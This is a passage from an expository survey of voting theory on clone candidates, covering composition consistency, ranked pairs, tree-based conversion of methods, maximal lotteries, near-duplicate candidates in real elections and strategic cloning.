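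### Ranked pairs and its tiebreakers

Ranked pairs elects a1 alone in this example. It locks in the clones' wins over b and b's win over c, ignores c's wins over the clones, and then locks in a1's win over a2.

Berker and colleagues prove that ranked pairs is composition consistent if one fixed voter's ballot breaks ties between equal margins, as in Zavist and Tideman's repair. Their proof uses the fact that whenever x finishes above y in the final ranking, a chain of wins leads from x down the ranking to y, and each of those wins comes earlier in the method's list than y over x. Only one ranking has this property for a given list.

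Clones finish next to each other under this rule, and a chain between two of them only moves down the ranking, so it cannot leave their block. The rule therefore ranks the clones as it would if they were the only candidates. If we collapse each block into one candidate, the chains between blocks become shorter but remain valid, so the blocks are also in the right order. Under Schulze, by contrast, a chain between clones can pass through candidates outside the block.

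The anonymous version, which pools the winners from every voter's tiebreak, is not composition consistent. Suppose two voters cast the ballots abc and cba, so that every margin is zero. The first voter's tiebreak elects a and the second's elects c, so the pooled winners are a and c. But a and b are clones that tie with each other, and as a group they tie with c, so composition consistency requires all three to win.

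### Two versions of the uncovered set

The uncovered set is another method that depends only on who beats whom. One version excludes a candidate x if some y beats x and every candidate who beats y also beats x. Berker and colleagues prove that this version is composition consistent.

Another version drops the requirement that y beat x. It excludes x if every candidate who beats y also beats x, and some candidate beats x but not y. The two versions agree when no pair of candidates ties, but with ties the second is not even independent of clones. Suppose a ties with b, so both win. If b is then replaced with three clones who beat one another in a cycle and each tie with a, nobody beats a, while every clone loses to another clone. This version therefore excludes all three clones and elects a alone, whereas the version that requires y to beat x keeps all four candidates.

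That tolerance has a cost, because the composition-consistent version elects a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. The results so far are as follows:

| Method | Independence of clones | Composition consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | Passes | Fails |
| Schulze | Passes | Fails |
| Split Cycle | Passes | Fails |
| Smith set | Passes | Fails |
| Ranked pairs, any order of equal wins | Fails | Fails |
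| Ranked pairs, one voter's tiebreak | Passes | Passes |
| Ranked pairs, pooled tiebreaks | Passes | Fails |
| Uncovered set, direct win required | Passes | Passes |
| Uncovered set, direct win not required | Fails | Fails |

### Why no anonymous ranking method passes

Berker and colleagues extend composition consistency to methods that rank all the candidates. To satisfy it, a method must rank the groups of clones as it would if each group were one candidate, then replace each group with the ranking it would give that group's members alone. If there are ties, the method outputs a set of rankings. They prove that no anonymous method can meet this condition.

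The ballots abc and cba are enough for the proof. If we group a with b, the group ties with c, so the output must include both orders of the two. Inside the group, a and b also tie, so the method must output abc, bac, cab and cba. If we group b with c instead, the same reasoning gives abc, acb, bca and cba. The two lists differ, so no method can output both.

The contradiction does not affect methods that only name winners, since both groupings make all three candidates win. It also depends on an exact tie, and Berker and colleagues point out that an odd number of voters avoids the problem. Exact ties are rare in large electorates, so the theorem matters little there, but a committee of six could easily divide evenly.

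Ranked pairs also meets composition consistency for rankings when one voter's ballot breaks ties. So does a method that Berker and colleagues build from repeated instant-runoff counts. They start from the elimination method of Freeman and colleagues, which chooses each candidate to eliminate by running a full instant-runoff count on the reversed ballots. Because instant-runoff voting is independent of clones, the eliminations remove one whole clone set before moving on to the next. The members of the last clone set then compete as if nobody else had stood.

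When one voter's ballot is used to break ties, this method's choice of winner is composition consistent, but its rankings still are not. The rankings become composition consistent too if the method itself, instead of instant-runoff voting, is used to find each candidate to eliminate.

### Converting other methods with a tree

Clone sets can overlap, so simply collapsing all of them before counting is not a general way to make a method composition consistent. With the ballots abcd and dcab, for example, the clone sets {a, b, c} and {c, d} share c, so they cannot both become single candidates.

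Berker and colleagues solve this with a tree that Elkind and colleagues had used to represent clone sets. The tree starts with all the candidates and divides them into smaller and smaller groups, with single candidates at the ends. It has two kinds of branching point:

- At a free point, no combination of two or more branches forms a clone set, except all of them together.
- At an ordered point, every voter ranks the branches in one fixed order or its exact reverse, so any neighbouring branches form a clone set.

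In the example, the root of the tree is an ordered node with the branches {a, b}, c and d. The branch {a, b} divides into a and b.

The conversion works for any neutral method. It starts at the top and treats each branch as one candidate. At a free point, it runs the method on all the branches and continues into the winners. At an ordered point, it runs the method on only the first two branches. It then continues into the first branch if the first wins, the last branch if the second wins, and all the branches if the two tie.

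Comparing two branches is enough at an ordered point because every pair divides the voters in the same way. If most voters prefer the second branch to the first, the same voters prefer the last branch to all the others. In the example, the voters split one to one at the top, so all three branches continue if the method is anonymous. Both voters prefer a to b, so a, c and d win if the method also follows unanimous preferences.

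On the twelve-voter profile, the converted form of instant-runoff voting elects a2. It chooses the a group over b and c, and then a2 over a1.

### What the conversion preserves and loses

The conversion changes nothing when a profile has no clone sets or when the method is already composition consistent. It also preserves anonymity, Condorcet consistency and the property of always electing a single winner. If the original method always elects from the Smith set, so does the converted one.

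Laffond and his co-authors had proposed a different repair, which adds winners to a method's output until the method is composition consistent. Adding winners creates more ties and can make the method lose Condorcet consistency.

The tree can also make counting easier. Building it for n voters and m candidates takes at most on the order of nm³ steps. The method then never handles more candidates at once than the largest free point has branches (or two, if there is no free point). This helps with methods such as the original ranked pairs, which are hard to compute only when there are many candidates.

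However, the conversion can destroy monotonicity. Berker and colleagues give an example with plurality voting and eleven voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | a1, a2, a3, b |
| 4 | a3, a1, a2, b |
| 2 | a2, a3, a1, b |
| 3 | b, a1, a2, a3 |

The three clones win as a group by eight votes to three. Within the group, a1 has five first places, a3 has four and a2 has two, so a1 wins. Now one of b's supporters moves a1 to the top and votes a1, b, a2, a3. This ballot separates the clones, and no clone set remains. The converted method becomes ordinary plurality, and a3 wins with four first places to a1's three, so ranking a1 higher on one ballot has made it lose.

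The same ballot can hurt a voter who casts it. If a twelfth person joins the original eleven and votes a1, b, a2, a3, the winner changes from a1 to a3, this voter's last choice. Under plurality without the conversion, adding a ballot never replaces the winner with a candidate ranked lower on that ballot.

Candidates with no chance of winning can also affect the result. In the 15-voter example, the converted Schulze method elects a1. Suppose z enters, two voters rank z between a1 and a2, and the other 13 rank z last. Although z loses heavily to everyone, a1 and a2 are no longer clones, so they tie again. The conversion therefore doesn't preserve independence of Smith-dominated alternatives, which the Schulze method satisfies.

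Berker and colleagues prove that the conversion preserves weaker versions of all three properties, which cover only changes that leave the clone sets intact. They defend this restriction by interpreting clone sets as reflecting candidates' positions in a shared space, which a realistic change to the ballots would not alter. This defense is hard to accept for a large electorate, where one unusual voter can rank another candidate between two who stand very close together.

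### Tideman's objection

The conversion is open to Tideman's 1987 objection to searching for clones before the count. A single ballot can change the winner even when the margins before and after the change are large, as multiplying the eleven-voter example by 1,000 shows. The converted method elects a1, who leads a3 within the group by 5,000 first places to 4,000. If one of the 11,000 voters moves a1 above b, a3 wins instead, leading a1 by 4,000 to 2,001.

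Tideman objects for the same reason to methods that look for a Condorcet winner first and use another rule if there is none. But small changes in the ballots don't change who the Condorcet winner is unless one of the winner's head-to-head contests is almost tied. A single ballot can break up a clone set of any kind, so the objection is much stronger against methods that search for clones.

This does not count against composition consistency itself, because ranked pairs with one voter's tiebreak never searches for clones. Changing a single ballot moves each margin by at most 2, so it can change the winner only if some margins that the clones do not share were already almost equal, or if that ballot is the one that breaks ties.

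Berker and colleagues concede that clone sets are unlikely in political elections, so the conversion would rarely change anything there. They see more use for it when the voters are not people. For example, when a search engine combines several ranking algorithms, copied web pages might appear next to each other in every ranking.

### Methods that elect by lottery

Ties cause much of the difficulty in combining composition consistency with equal treatment of voters. A method can instead give each candidate a probability of winning. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) adapts both clone criteria to such methods. Independence of clones then requires that adding clones not change the probability of any candidate outside the clone group. Composition consistency also requires the clones to divide their group's probability in the same proportions as if they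 were the only candidates.

Random dictatorship, which draws one voter and elects that voter's favourite, shows the difference. Suppose six voters cast these ballots:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b', b |
| 1 | a, b, b' |
| 3 | b, b', a |

Three voters rank a first and three rank b first, so random dictatorship elects each with probability 1/2. Removing b' would not change these probabilities. Four of the six voters prefer b to b' and the other two prefer b', so in a contest between the clones alone, b would win with probability 2/3 and b' with probability 1/3. Composition consistency therefore requires probabilities of 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for b'. Random dictatorship instead gives b' a probability of zero, because both voters who prefer b' to b rank a first.

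Brandl and colleagues prove that no method without lotteries can satisfy both composition consistency and population consistency, given a few basic conditions such as that ties be rare. Population consistency is a weaker form of Goto's condition on combining two groups of voters. It requires the combined electorate to accept any outcome that both groups accept, but allows it to accept others too. The conflict remains when independence of clones replaces composition consistency.

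With lotteries, exactly one method satisfies both criteria under the same basic conditions. It chooses a maximal lottery, which extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to lotteries. Let M(x, y) be the margin of x over y, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that lotteries p and q give to candidate x. Then p is maximal if the sum of p(x)q(y)M(x, y) over all x and y is at least zero for every q. In other words, if we draw one candidate from p and another from any other lottery, the expected margin of the first over the second is never negative. Such a lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem.

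In the twelve-voter cycle without the clone (a over b by 4, b over c by 6, c over a by 2), the maximal lottery assigns probability 1/2 to a, 1/6 to b and 1/3 to c. Its expected margin against each candidate is zero. Against a, for example, it is 1/3 × 2 − 1/6 × 4 = 0. When a1 and a2 replace a, the maximal lottery gives all of a's 1/2 to a2 and nothing to a1, because a2 beats a1. The probabilities of b and c stay the same.

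The maximal lottery always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, so chance matters only in elections without one. Random dictatorship, by contrast, leaves the result to chance unless all voters share a favourite. Even so, in the twelve-voter example b would win one time in six, although two thirds of the voters prefer either clone to b.

Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election. They consider it more suitable for decisions that a group repeats, such as where to have lunch, because luck evens out over time. A group can also avoid drawing lots by treating the probabilities as shares of a budget or of time.

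## Near-duplicates in real elections

One unusual ballot is enough to stop two candidates from being clones, as in the Florida example. Delemazure found no pair of clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections, although parties there often run several candidates in the same council area. In politics, methods that pass the criterion must therefore be applied to approximate clones, whom most but not all voters rank next to each other.

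### Measuring how close two candidates are

Delemazure measures the distance between two candidates in two ways:

- α is the share of voters who do not rank the two next to each other.
- β is the average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates that it would take, per ballot, to bring the two together.

Exact clones score zero on both measures. With three candidates the measures are equal, because at most one candidate can stand between the other two. With more candidates, one measure can rise while the other falls. In an election with ten candidates, suppose 70% of voters rank x and y together and the other 30% rank them first and last. Then α is 0.3 and β is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If instead 60% rank them together and the other 40% rank them first and third, α rises to 0.4 because fewer voters rank them together, but β falls to 0.4 because no voter puts more than one candidate between them.

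A ballot ranking m candidates has m − 1 adjacent pairs out of m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the average pair is adjacent on a fraction 2/m of the ballots, regardless of voters' preferences. With four candidates, at least one pair must be adjacent on at least half of the ballots.

### One ballot is enough

The obvious way to extend the criterion is to apply its two conditions to every pair whose α is below some small limit. Delemazure proves that no method that follows majority rule between two candidates can meet this requirement, however small the limit. The proof uses three kinds of ballot:

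| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| k | abc |
| k | cba |
| 1 | acb |

Here b and c are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so their α is 1/(2k + 1), which falls below any limit if k is large enough.

1. Suppose a or b wins. If a leaves, b must win as the remaining member of that pair. But c beats b by k + 1 votes to k.
2. Suppose c wins. If b leaves, c must win as the remaining member of the other pair. But a beats c by k + 1 votes to k.

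Somebody has to win, so no such method exists. With k at one million, a single voter among 2,000,001 produces the contradiction.

The result is less damaging than it sounds. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, and the requirement would have b win when a leaves, even though the deciding voter ranks a first and b last. Delemazure himself suggests that the requirement may be too strong.

### A weaker test and how methods fail it

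He therefore tries a weaker version that requires only that one of the two candidates can leave without changing whether the pair wins or which outsiders win. This still forbids mutual spoiling, where either candidate would win without the other but both lose when they run together, but it allows one candidate to spoil the election for the other if the reverse is not also true. Electing a in the profile above satisfies this version, because a also wins if b leaves.

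With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all fail even this version for every α above zero. Delemazure's example for instant-runoff voting works with 405 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 100 | abcd |
| 100 | bacd |
| 100 | dabc |
| 101 | cdab |
| 2 | adbc |
| 2 | bdac |

Only the last four voters separate a from b, about 1% of the electorate. The count depends on who stands:

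| Candidates | First places | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four | a 102, b 102, c 101, d 100 | d and then c drop out, and a beats b by 303 to 102 |
| Without a | b 202, d 102, c 101 | c drops out, and d beats b by 203 to 202 |
| Without b | a 202, d 102, c 101 | c drops out, and d beats a by 203 to 202 |

A member of the pair wins only if both run. If either withdraws, two of the four unusual ballots go to d, which puts d ahead of c and changes who is eliminated first.

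For ranked pairs, he uses a profile in which a and b protect each other. With 226 voters, 13 of whom separate the two, the head-to-head wins are as follows (c and d tie):

| Win | Margin | All four | Without a | Without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 206 | Locks in | – | – |
| b over c | 12 | Locks in | Locks in | – |
| c over a | 8 | Ignores | – | Locks in |
| a over d | 4 | Locks in | – | Locks in |
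| d over b | 2 | Locks in | Locks in | – |
| Winner | | a | d | c |

Candidate a needs b to hold off c, and b cannot beat d alone. The Schulze method elects the same three winners. It is an open question whether any sensible method passes the weaker test with four or more candidates.

### Why the counterexamples are close elections

All these examples necessarily involve a near tie at some point in the count. If we remove the few ballots that rank another candidate between the two near-duplicates, the two become exact clones, and a method that is independent of clones treats them correctly. The method can fail in the full election only if the removed ballots change the outcome, either when both candidates stand or when one has withdrawn.

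The exact criterion offers some protection against near-duplicates. Suppose 1% of voters rank another candidate between two similar candidates. If those voters could not have changed the outcome, whether or not one of the pair ran, a method that meets the criterion treats the pair as it would treat clones. Plurality doesn't offer this protection, because it can fail the criterion by a wide margin even when no voter ranks anyone between the two.

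The protection under instant-runoff voting is weaker than it may appear from the final result. In the example with 405 voters, candidate a wins the last round by 201 votes, but the four candidates start within two votes of one another. A few ballots can decide who is eliminated early, and therefore who wins the election.

### What survives

The results are better with three candidates. If we leave aside profiles where the method declares a tie, ranked pairs and Schulze pass the weaker test for any pair of candidates, however far apart. Instant-runoff voting passes if α is at most one third.

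Under instant-runoff voting, let a and b be the approximate clones and c the third candidate. If a or b is eliminated first, that candidate could have stayed out of the race without affecting the rest of the count. Otherwise c is eliminated first, so at most a third of voters rank c first. At most another third rank c between a and b, and the rest rank both above c. One of the two, say a, is ahead of c on at least half of the ballots that rank c in the middle. If b leaves, c therefore gets at most a third plus a sixth of the votes against a, which is half, so a wins unless there is an exact tie.

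Alaska's 2022 House election shows that this guarantees little. Among voters who ranked at least two of the three candidates, 14% put Peltola between Begich and Palin, well under the limit of one third. The election passes the weaker test because Peltola would also have won without Begich, but it fails the stronger one because Begich would have won without Palin.

Condorcet methods pass the weaker test whenever there is a Condorcet winner, since at least one of the pair is not that candidate and can be removed without changing the result. Delemazure extends this to Smith sets of up to three candidates for methods such as ranked pairs and Schulze, if no two candidates tie head to head. These cases cover nearly all political elections. *BallotRank* (2026), a study of a new way to resolve majority cycles, reports a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of the 1,070 Scottish elections and in all but two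 of 538 American ones. Condorcet winners are less common in online polls, and only 74% of 22,309 polls from CIVS had one.

### Scottish councillors, skaters and statements

Delemazure then tested four methods on three collections of real rankings:

- The Scottish elections had between 3 and 14 candidates. Voters were filling several seats at once, but he recounted the ballots as if for a single winner.
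- In 48 figure-skating competitions, panels of seven to nine judges ranked between 14 and 30 skaters.
- In 2,581 small deliberation groups, five people ranked four statements on a topic such as climate change. An AI system had written each statement to sum up the group's opinions.

Exact clones were common in the small electorates. They occurred in 22 of the 48 skating competitions, where judges largely agreed, and in 943 (36.5%) of the deliberation groups. Random rankings by five people would produce them in about 17% of groups.

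In Scotland, the closest pair of candidates in each election had an α of 0.24 on average, so about three quarters of voters ranked the two next to each other. With seven candidates, an average pair would be adjacent on only two ballots in seven. Party explains most of the difference. Of the more than 660 pairs with an α of 0.2 or less, 99.4% belonged to the same party. The closest pair from different parties had an average α of 0.45.

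The next table gives the share of pairs that passed the stronger test, under which either candidate can leave and the other must inherit any win. Close pairs are those with an α above zero and up to 0.2. (The caption of Delemazure's own table describes the figures as rates of violation, but they are rates of success, as the 100% for exact clones under instant-runoff voting confirms.)

| Method | Scotland, close pairs | Scotland, all pairs | Deliberation, exact clones | Deliberation, close pairs |
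|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 94% | 76% | 100% | 85% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 78% | 100% | 83% |
| Borda | 84% | 72% | 91% | 71% |
| Plurality | 84% | 66% | 91% | 73% |

For close pairs in Scotland, the two methods that are independent of clones failed 6% of the time and the other two 16%. All four did better on close pairs than on pairs in general. In figure skating, every method passed for every close pair, because most competitions had a clear winner and no withdrawal could change the result.

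The 6% probably overstates the problem for ranked pairs. In 98% of the Scottish elections, removing a losing candidate never changed the ranked pairs winner. Most of the method's failures must therefore come from cases where the winner is removed and a less popular colleague loses, which few people would blame on the method. Removing a losing candidate could change the result in 32% of elections under plurality, 16% under Borda and 7% under instant-runoff voting.

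The weaker test was too easy to distinguish between the methods, since each passed it for at least 90% of all pairs in every collection. In the deliberation groups, instant-runoff voting failed it less often for pairs that nobody ranked together (3%) than for pairs that two of the five people separated (5%). The pairs furthest apart often consist of a favourite and a candidate with no chance of winning, who can always be removed without changing the winner.

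### What incomplete ballots hide

Scottish voters may rank as few candidates as they like, but Delemazure kept only the ballots that ranked every candidate. This left between 43 and 2,905 ballots per election, from totals of up to 14,217. People who rank every candidate may vote differently from those who rank only their own party's candidates.

In the Alaska election, dropping the voters who ranked only one candidate changes the outcome. Palin is then eliminated first, Begich wins, and there is no spoiler.

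Complete ballots can also make candidates look less alike than they are. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, point out that voters can hardly rank more than eight candidates without ordering the lower end arbitrarily. A voter may then place candidates they consider equally bad far apart on the ballot.

### How often losing candidates change the result

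Counts of spoilers include more than near-duplicates, since a spoiler need not resemble any other candidate. In their 182 American elections, Graham-Squire and McCune found three (1.6%) in which removing one or more losing candidates would have changed the instant-runoff winner. They left out elections with an outright winner in the first round, at least 100 by their estimate, and including them would have lowered the rate. They may also have missed some spoilers, because they could not test every combination of losers when the field was large. The 2013 Minneapolis mayoral race had 35 candidates, which allows billions of combinations.

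Their ballot counts also make it possible to work out how close each spoiler was to the candidate who would otherwise have won. The shares below cover voters who ranked at least two of the final three candidates:

| Election | Spoiler | Would have won | Voters who separated the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | Palin | Begich | 14% |
| Burlington, mayor, 2009 | Wright | Montroll | 28% |
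| Minneapolis, Ward 2, 2021 | Arab | Gordon | 32% |

The average for any three candidates is one third, so only the Alaskan pair was much closer than chance. In Burlington, the candidate nearest to Montroll was the winner, Kiss, and 17% of voters separated the two. Three elections are too few for a firm conclusion, but they fit the expectation that, under a method independent of clones, the remaining spoilers are mostly not duplicates.

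Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, which examined 999 multi-seat Scottish elections. The single transferable vote, the multi-seat form of instant-runoff voting that Scotland uses, had spoilers in 49 of them. The multi-seat form of plurality, which elects the candidates with the most first-place votes, would have had spoilers in 105.

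Brubach and colleagues call two candidates strongly similar if the supporters of each prefer the other to everyone else. Under the plurality form, 41% of spoilers were strongly similar to the candidate they kept out. Under the Scottish system, only one election had such a spoiler, in Aberdeenshire in 2012. Some of the other Scottish cases have causes that don't exist in single-winner elections. For example, removing a candidate also removes the ballots that rank nobody else, which lowers the number of votes needed for a seat. When Brubach and colleagues held that number fixed, 15 of the 66 spoilers disappeared.

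### Adding clones to real ballots

Brubach and colleagues also inserted artificial clones into the Scottish ballots, one at a time, next to a candidate who had really stood. They varied how many ballots put the clone above the original. The table gives the number of elections, out of 999, in which cloning at least one candidate had the stated effect:

| Method | Effect | Clone never above | Above on 10% | Above on half |
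|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality form | A winner and the clone both lose | 0 | 139 | 793 |
| Borda, unranked candidates get no points | A winner and the clone both lose | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| Borda, unranked candidates get no points | A loser wins a seat, the clone does not | 223 | 181 | 4 |
| Borda, unranked candidates get the next rank's points | A loser wins a seat, the clone does not | 770 | 758 | 479 |
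| Single transferable vote | Either effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results show that the failures of plurality and Borda are not confined to invented profiles. In about four elections out of five, adding an evenly matched clone could have made some winner lose a seat under the plurality form. In about as many elections, adding a weaker clone could have gotten some loser elected under one version of Borda. A party would still have to know which candidate to clone, and the experiment assumes that nobody else changes how they vote.

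Clones sometimes changed the outcome under the single transferable vote. In 191 to 259 elections, a winner's clone took a second seat, which is reasonable if the party had votes to spare. In another 12 to 36, a clone that won no seat changed which non-clones were elected. Independence of clones rules out this second effect when there is only one seat to fill.

### Finding near-duplicates by computer

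To study larger groups of similar candidates, or to merge them before a count, we first have to find them. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) shows that how hard they are to find depends on which kind of imperfection we allow.

Near-duplicates are easy to find if the definition requires only that a given number of voters rank the whole group together. A computer can take each set of consecutive candidates on each ballot and count how many other voters also rank them consecutively.

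The alternative is to require every voter to rank the group almost together, with at most q outsiders in between. Deciding whether a group of a given size exists is then NP-complete, which means that no known procedure is fast in every case. One ballot is not enough to tell which candidates in a run are outsiders. A search is still practical when q is small. It starts from a run on one ballot that is slightly longer than the group. If another voter spreads the remaining candidates too widely, either the highest or the lowest of them on that ballot must be an outsider, so the search tries removing each. It removes at most q outsiders, so each starting run leads to at most about 2^q branches.

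Dividing all the candidates into such groups is harder. Under both definitions, the problem is easy if no group has more than two members, but NP-complete once groups of three are allowed. If the same voters must recognise every group, even dividing the candidates into pairs is NP-complete.

### Options that are cheap to copy

Many votes are on options that anyone can duplicate, whereas a new candidate for office must be a person willing to run. Berker and colleagues mention drafts of an organisation's guiding principles, where a member can submit a lightly edited copy of an existing text, and public rankings of AI models such as Chatbot Arena, where a developer can enter a second version with slightly different training. Exact clones can be common in such settings even when nobody is trying to create them, as in the deliberation groups, which had similar statements and five voters each.

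## Is independence of clones a test of fairness?

Where copies cost almost nothing, whoever submits the most of them can decide the result under many voting methods. Most people would call that unfair. The case for treating independence of clones as a test of fairness has three steps:

1. Parties and other nominators decide how many similar candidates stand, so that number should not determine which side wins.
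2. If every voter ranks certain candidates next to each other, those candidates are probably similar.
3. A method whose result changes when somebody adds a clone therefore rewards something arbitrary.

Each step is open to objection.

### Who decides how many candidates stand

Voters usually have no say in how many candidates each side nominates. Tideman thought people would widely agree that his childhood trick of nominating Michelle's best friend should not work. Political parties guard against such tricks by nominating one candidate each, but he points out that this keeps the full electorate from choosing among similar candidates. Under a method that is independent of clones, a party can nominate several similar candidates without risking the seat.

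Adding a clone does not always make the result worse. In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011) imagine a website that asks consumers to vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty percent prefer Sony to Nikon and Nikon to Kodak, and the other 40% have the opposite order. With one model per brand, everybody votes for Nikon, so it wins. If Sony enters two similar models, its supporters vote for both, and a Sony wins with 60% to Nikon's 40%.

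Most consumers prefer Sony to Nikon, so someone who believes in majority rule will think the second result is right. The objection to this method is that the winner depends on how many models Sony entered. Independence of clones rules out that dependence, but we need another principle, such as majority rule, to decide which of the two results is correct.

### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

Defenders of the Borda count reply that extra candidates provide information. According to Tideman, Borda reasoned that every candidate ranked below x should add equally to the estimate of x's merit. Maskin notes that Donald Saari has defended the method on geometric grounds. Maskin's own defence, which is the basis for his weaker version of Arrow's condition, is that a candidate ranked between x and y is a sign of a strong preference between them.

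Maskin imagines an outside observer who sees a voter's ranking but not how much the voter values each candidate. The observer has no reason to treat the candidates differently, so swapping their names changes none of the probabilities. Maskin calls this assumption exchangeability. Suppose a voter values three candidates at 10, 6 and 0, and the observer does not know which is which. If the voter ranks z in the middle, x and y differ by 10. If z is at the top they differ by 6, and if z is at the bottom they differ by 4, so the average over these two cases is 5. The same reasoning works for any three values, because the gap between top and bottom is always larger than either gap next to the middle.

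Maskin prefers this indirect evidence to asking voters how strongly they feel. We can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but he knows of no similar test for strength of preference. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two candidates.

The inference fails if x's party nominates z because z resembles x. In Maskin's own example from earlier, where 45% of voters rank the candidates xzy and 55% rank them yxz, Borda elects x only because its clone z stands. These ballots are consistent with the following values:

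| Share of voters | Value of x | Value of z | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 55% | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The first group prefers x to y by 2, and the second prefers y to x by 9. Borda nevertheless gives x a two-point lead on each ballot in the first group and y only a one-point lead on each ballot in the second. Every voter ranks z just below x, so z comes between x and y exactly when the voter prefers x to y. The position of z therefore shows only which of the two the voter prefers, not how strongly.

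Maskin justifies exchangeability by supposing that society chooses its voting method long before it knows what the alternatives will be. At that point, z is as likely to be a copy of y as of x, and his inference holds on average. For example, suppose two of the three candidates are always near-copies, the third is 10 points away from both, and all arrangements are equally likely. If z is between x and y, x and y cannot be the near-copies, so they differ by about 10. If z is not between them, they are the near-copies half the time, so they differ by about 5 on average.

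But a party choosing a running mate knows which candidate it is copying, so it can place z next to x in every election and collect extra points that the average does not justify. Adopting Borda also gives the party a reason to do this, which changes the mix of candidates on which the average depends. Maskin's argument is therefore more convincing when nobody chooses the alternatives with the voting method in mind. He observes that even if strength of preference has no place in political elections, it is central to welfare economics, where the alternatives are policies. A government agency comparing a list of policies might reasonably use Borda if no department can pad the list with variants of its own proposal.

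### Candidates who are adjacent but not alike

Berker and colleagues acknowledge that clones may have nothing in common. For example, two extremists from opposite ends of the political spectrum are clones if every voter ranks them below all the other candidates.

This example does little to weaken the fairness argument if voters rank candidates by distance on a left-right line. Let L and R be the extremists and m any candidate between them. No voter can rank m last of the three, because voters to the left of m are closer to m than to R, and voters to the right are closer to m than to L. A ballot can therefore place L and R together only if it ranks m above both, so L and R are clones only if every voter prefers every candidate between them to either one.

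Any method that respects unanimous preferences will then reject both extremists. Independence of clones adds only that removing one of them must not change which of the other candidates wins. This requirement is reasonable whether or not L and R are alike.

Candidates are more likely to be clones by coincidence in small groups. With four candidates, any given pair is adjacent in half of all possible rankings. If five people rank the candidates at random, the chance that they all place that pair together is 1 in 32. There are six pairs, so about 17% of such groups contain clones. With 20 voters, the chance for a given pair falls to about one in a million. Adjacency on every ballot is therefore weak evidence of similarity in a small committee and very strong evidence in a large electorate, where it almost never occurs.

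The Scottish data suggest that candidates whom most voters rank together are similar, since nearly all the closest pairs belonged to the same party. For large electorates, this similarity is the useful thing to check.

### What a pass-or-fail test leaves out

Some failures of independence of clones matter more than others, even if clones are similar and their number is arbitrary. Tideman judged the failure "quite serious" for plurality, because of vote splitting, and for Borda, because adding clones helps the side that adds them. He found that clones can also help their own side under Copeland's method, Kemeny's method and several others, but he considered this less serious because those methods elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. He was even willing to accept minimax for the sake of simplicity.

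Methods that fail independence of clones can differ greatly in how often they fail in practice. In the experiment with Scottish ballots, an evenly matched clone could usually have made some winner lose a seat under the multi-seat form of plurality, whereas minimax fails only when three or more clones form a cycle, which is rare. A table that marks both methods "fails" hides this difference, and a complaint of unfairness is much weaker against a method that almost nobody could exploit.

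Passing the test can also have a drawback. Ranked pairs will honour a single win with a margin of m even if that means overriding any number of wins with margins of m − 1. Tideman admits that this might seem inappropriate, but he thinks a method based only on margins has to work this way to be independent of clones. If two wins by 10 votes could outweigh one win by 15, somebody could turn a single 10-vote win into two by cloning the loser, and so outweigh the 15-vote win. But ranked pairs also gives no extra weight to two such wins when the losers have nothing in common, which someone who values broad success against many different opponents may reasonably regret.

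### Deliberate nomination

Elkind and colleagues cite a 2010 New York Times report about a Republican political operative who recruited drifters and homeless people to run as Green Party candidates. The operative freely admitted that they might take some support from the Democrats. In India's 2014 election, Chandu Sahu of the Bharatiya Janata Party faced ten independents who shared his name.

Neither case fits the definition of clones exactly. The Green recruits only needed to attract a few people who would otherwise have voted for Democrats, even if other voters ranked the two parties far apart. Candidates with copied names can gain votes from people who mark the wrong name by mistake. If voters ranked all eleven Sahus together under instant-runoff voting, having so many Sahus would not help their opponents, but one of the namesakes might win, which independence of clones allows.

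Elkind and colleagues study cloning as a tool for campaign managers. In their model, a manager can replace any candidate with several clones, and each voter ranks those clones next to each other. The manager cannot control the order within the group, and all orders are equally likely. The cloning is q-successful if the manager's candidate was not winning before, and afterwards that candidate or one of their clones wins or ties for the win with probability at least q.

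In Tideman's school election, for example, suppose he has 13 supporters and Michelle has 23, and each of those 23 is equally likely to prefer Michelle or Charlotte. If Charlotte enters, Tideman has about a 60% chance of winning or tying. If a third friend also enters, and each of the 23 is equally likely to favour any of the three, his chance rises to about 98%.

If the manager could also dictate the order of the clones on each ballot, any candidate with even one first place could at least tie under plurality. The manager would divide each rival into as many clones as that rival has first places, so that each clone gets only one. Under a method that is independent of clones, no cloning succeeds, because a candidate or one of their clones wins only if that candidate would have won without cloning.

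In the model, the manager can also pay a price for each clone and look for the cheapest plan that works. A new candidate is riskier than a clone, because the manager has to find out where voters would rank the newcomer. But if the clone is an independent recruit, the manager may be unhappy when the recruit wins instead of the original. If only the original's victory counts as success, the probability of success under any neutral method is divided by the number of clones, including the original.

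Berker and colleagues report that a computer can easily find a successful plan under many common methods. Elkind and colleagues prove that some versions of the problem are NP-hard. NP-hardness gives limited protection, since a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy with five candidates.

### Candidates who gain by withdrawing

A candidate can also change the result by leaving the race. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, ask whether any voting method can remove the incentive to do so. They consider methods that choose one winner from whichever candidates stand, using only the voters' preferences among those candidates. There are at least three potential candidates, who have their own preferences about who should win. Two conditions apply:

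- Unanimity means that if all voters rank the same candidate first, that candidate wins.
- Candidate stability means that no candidate can get a result they like better by withdrawing when all the others stand.

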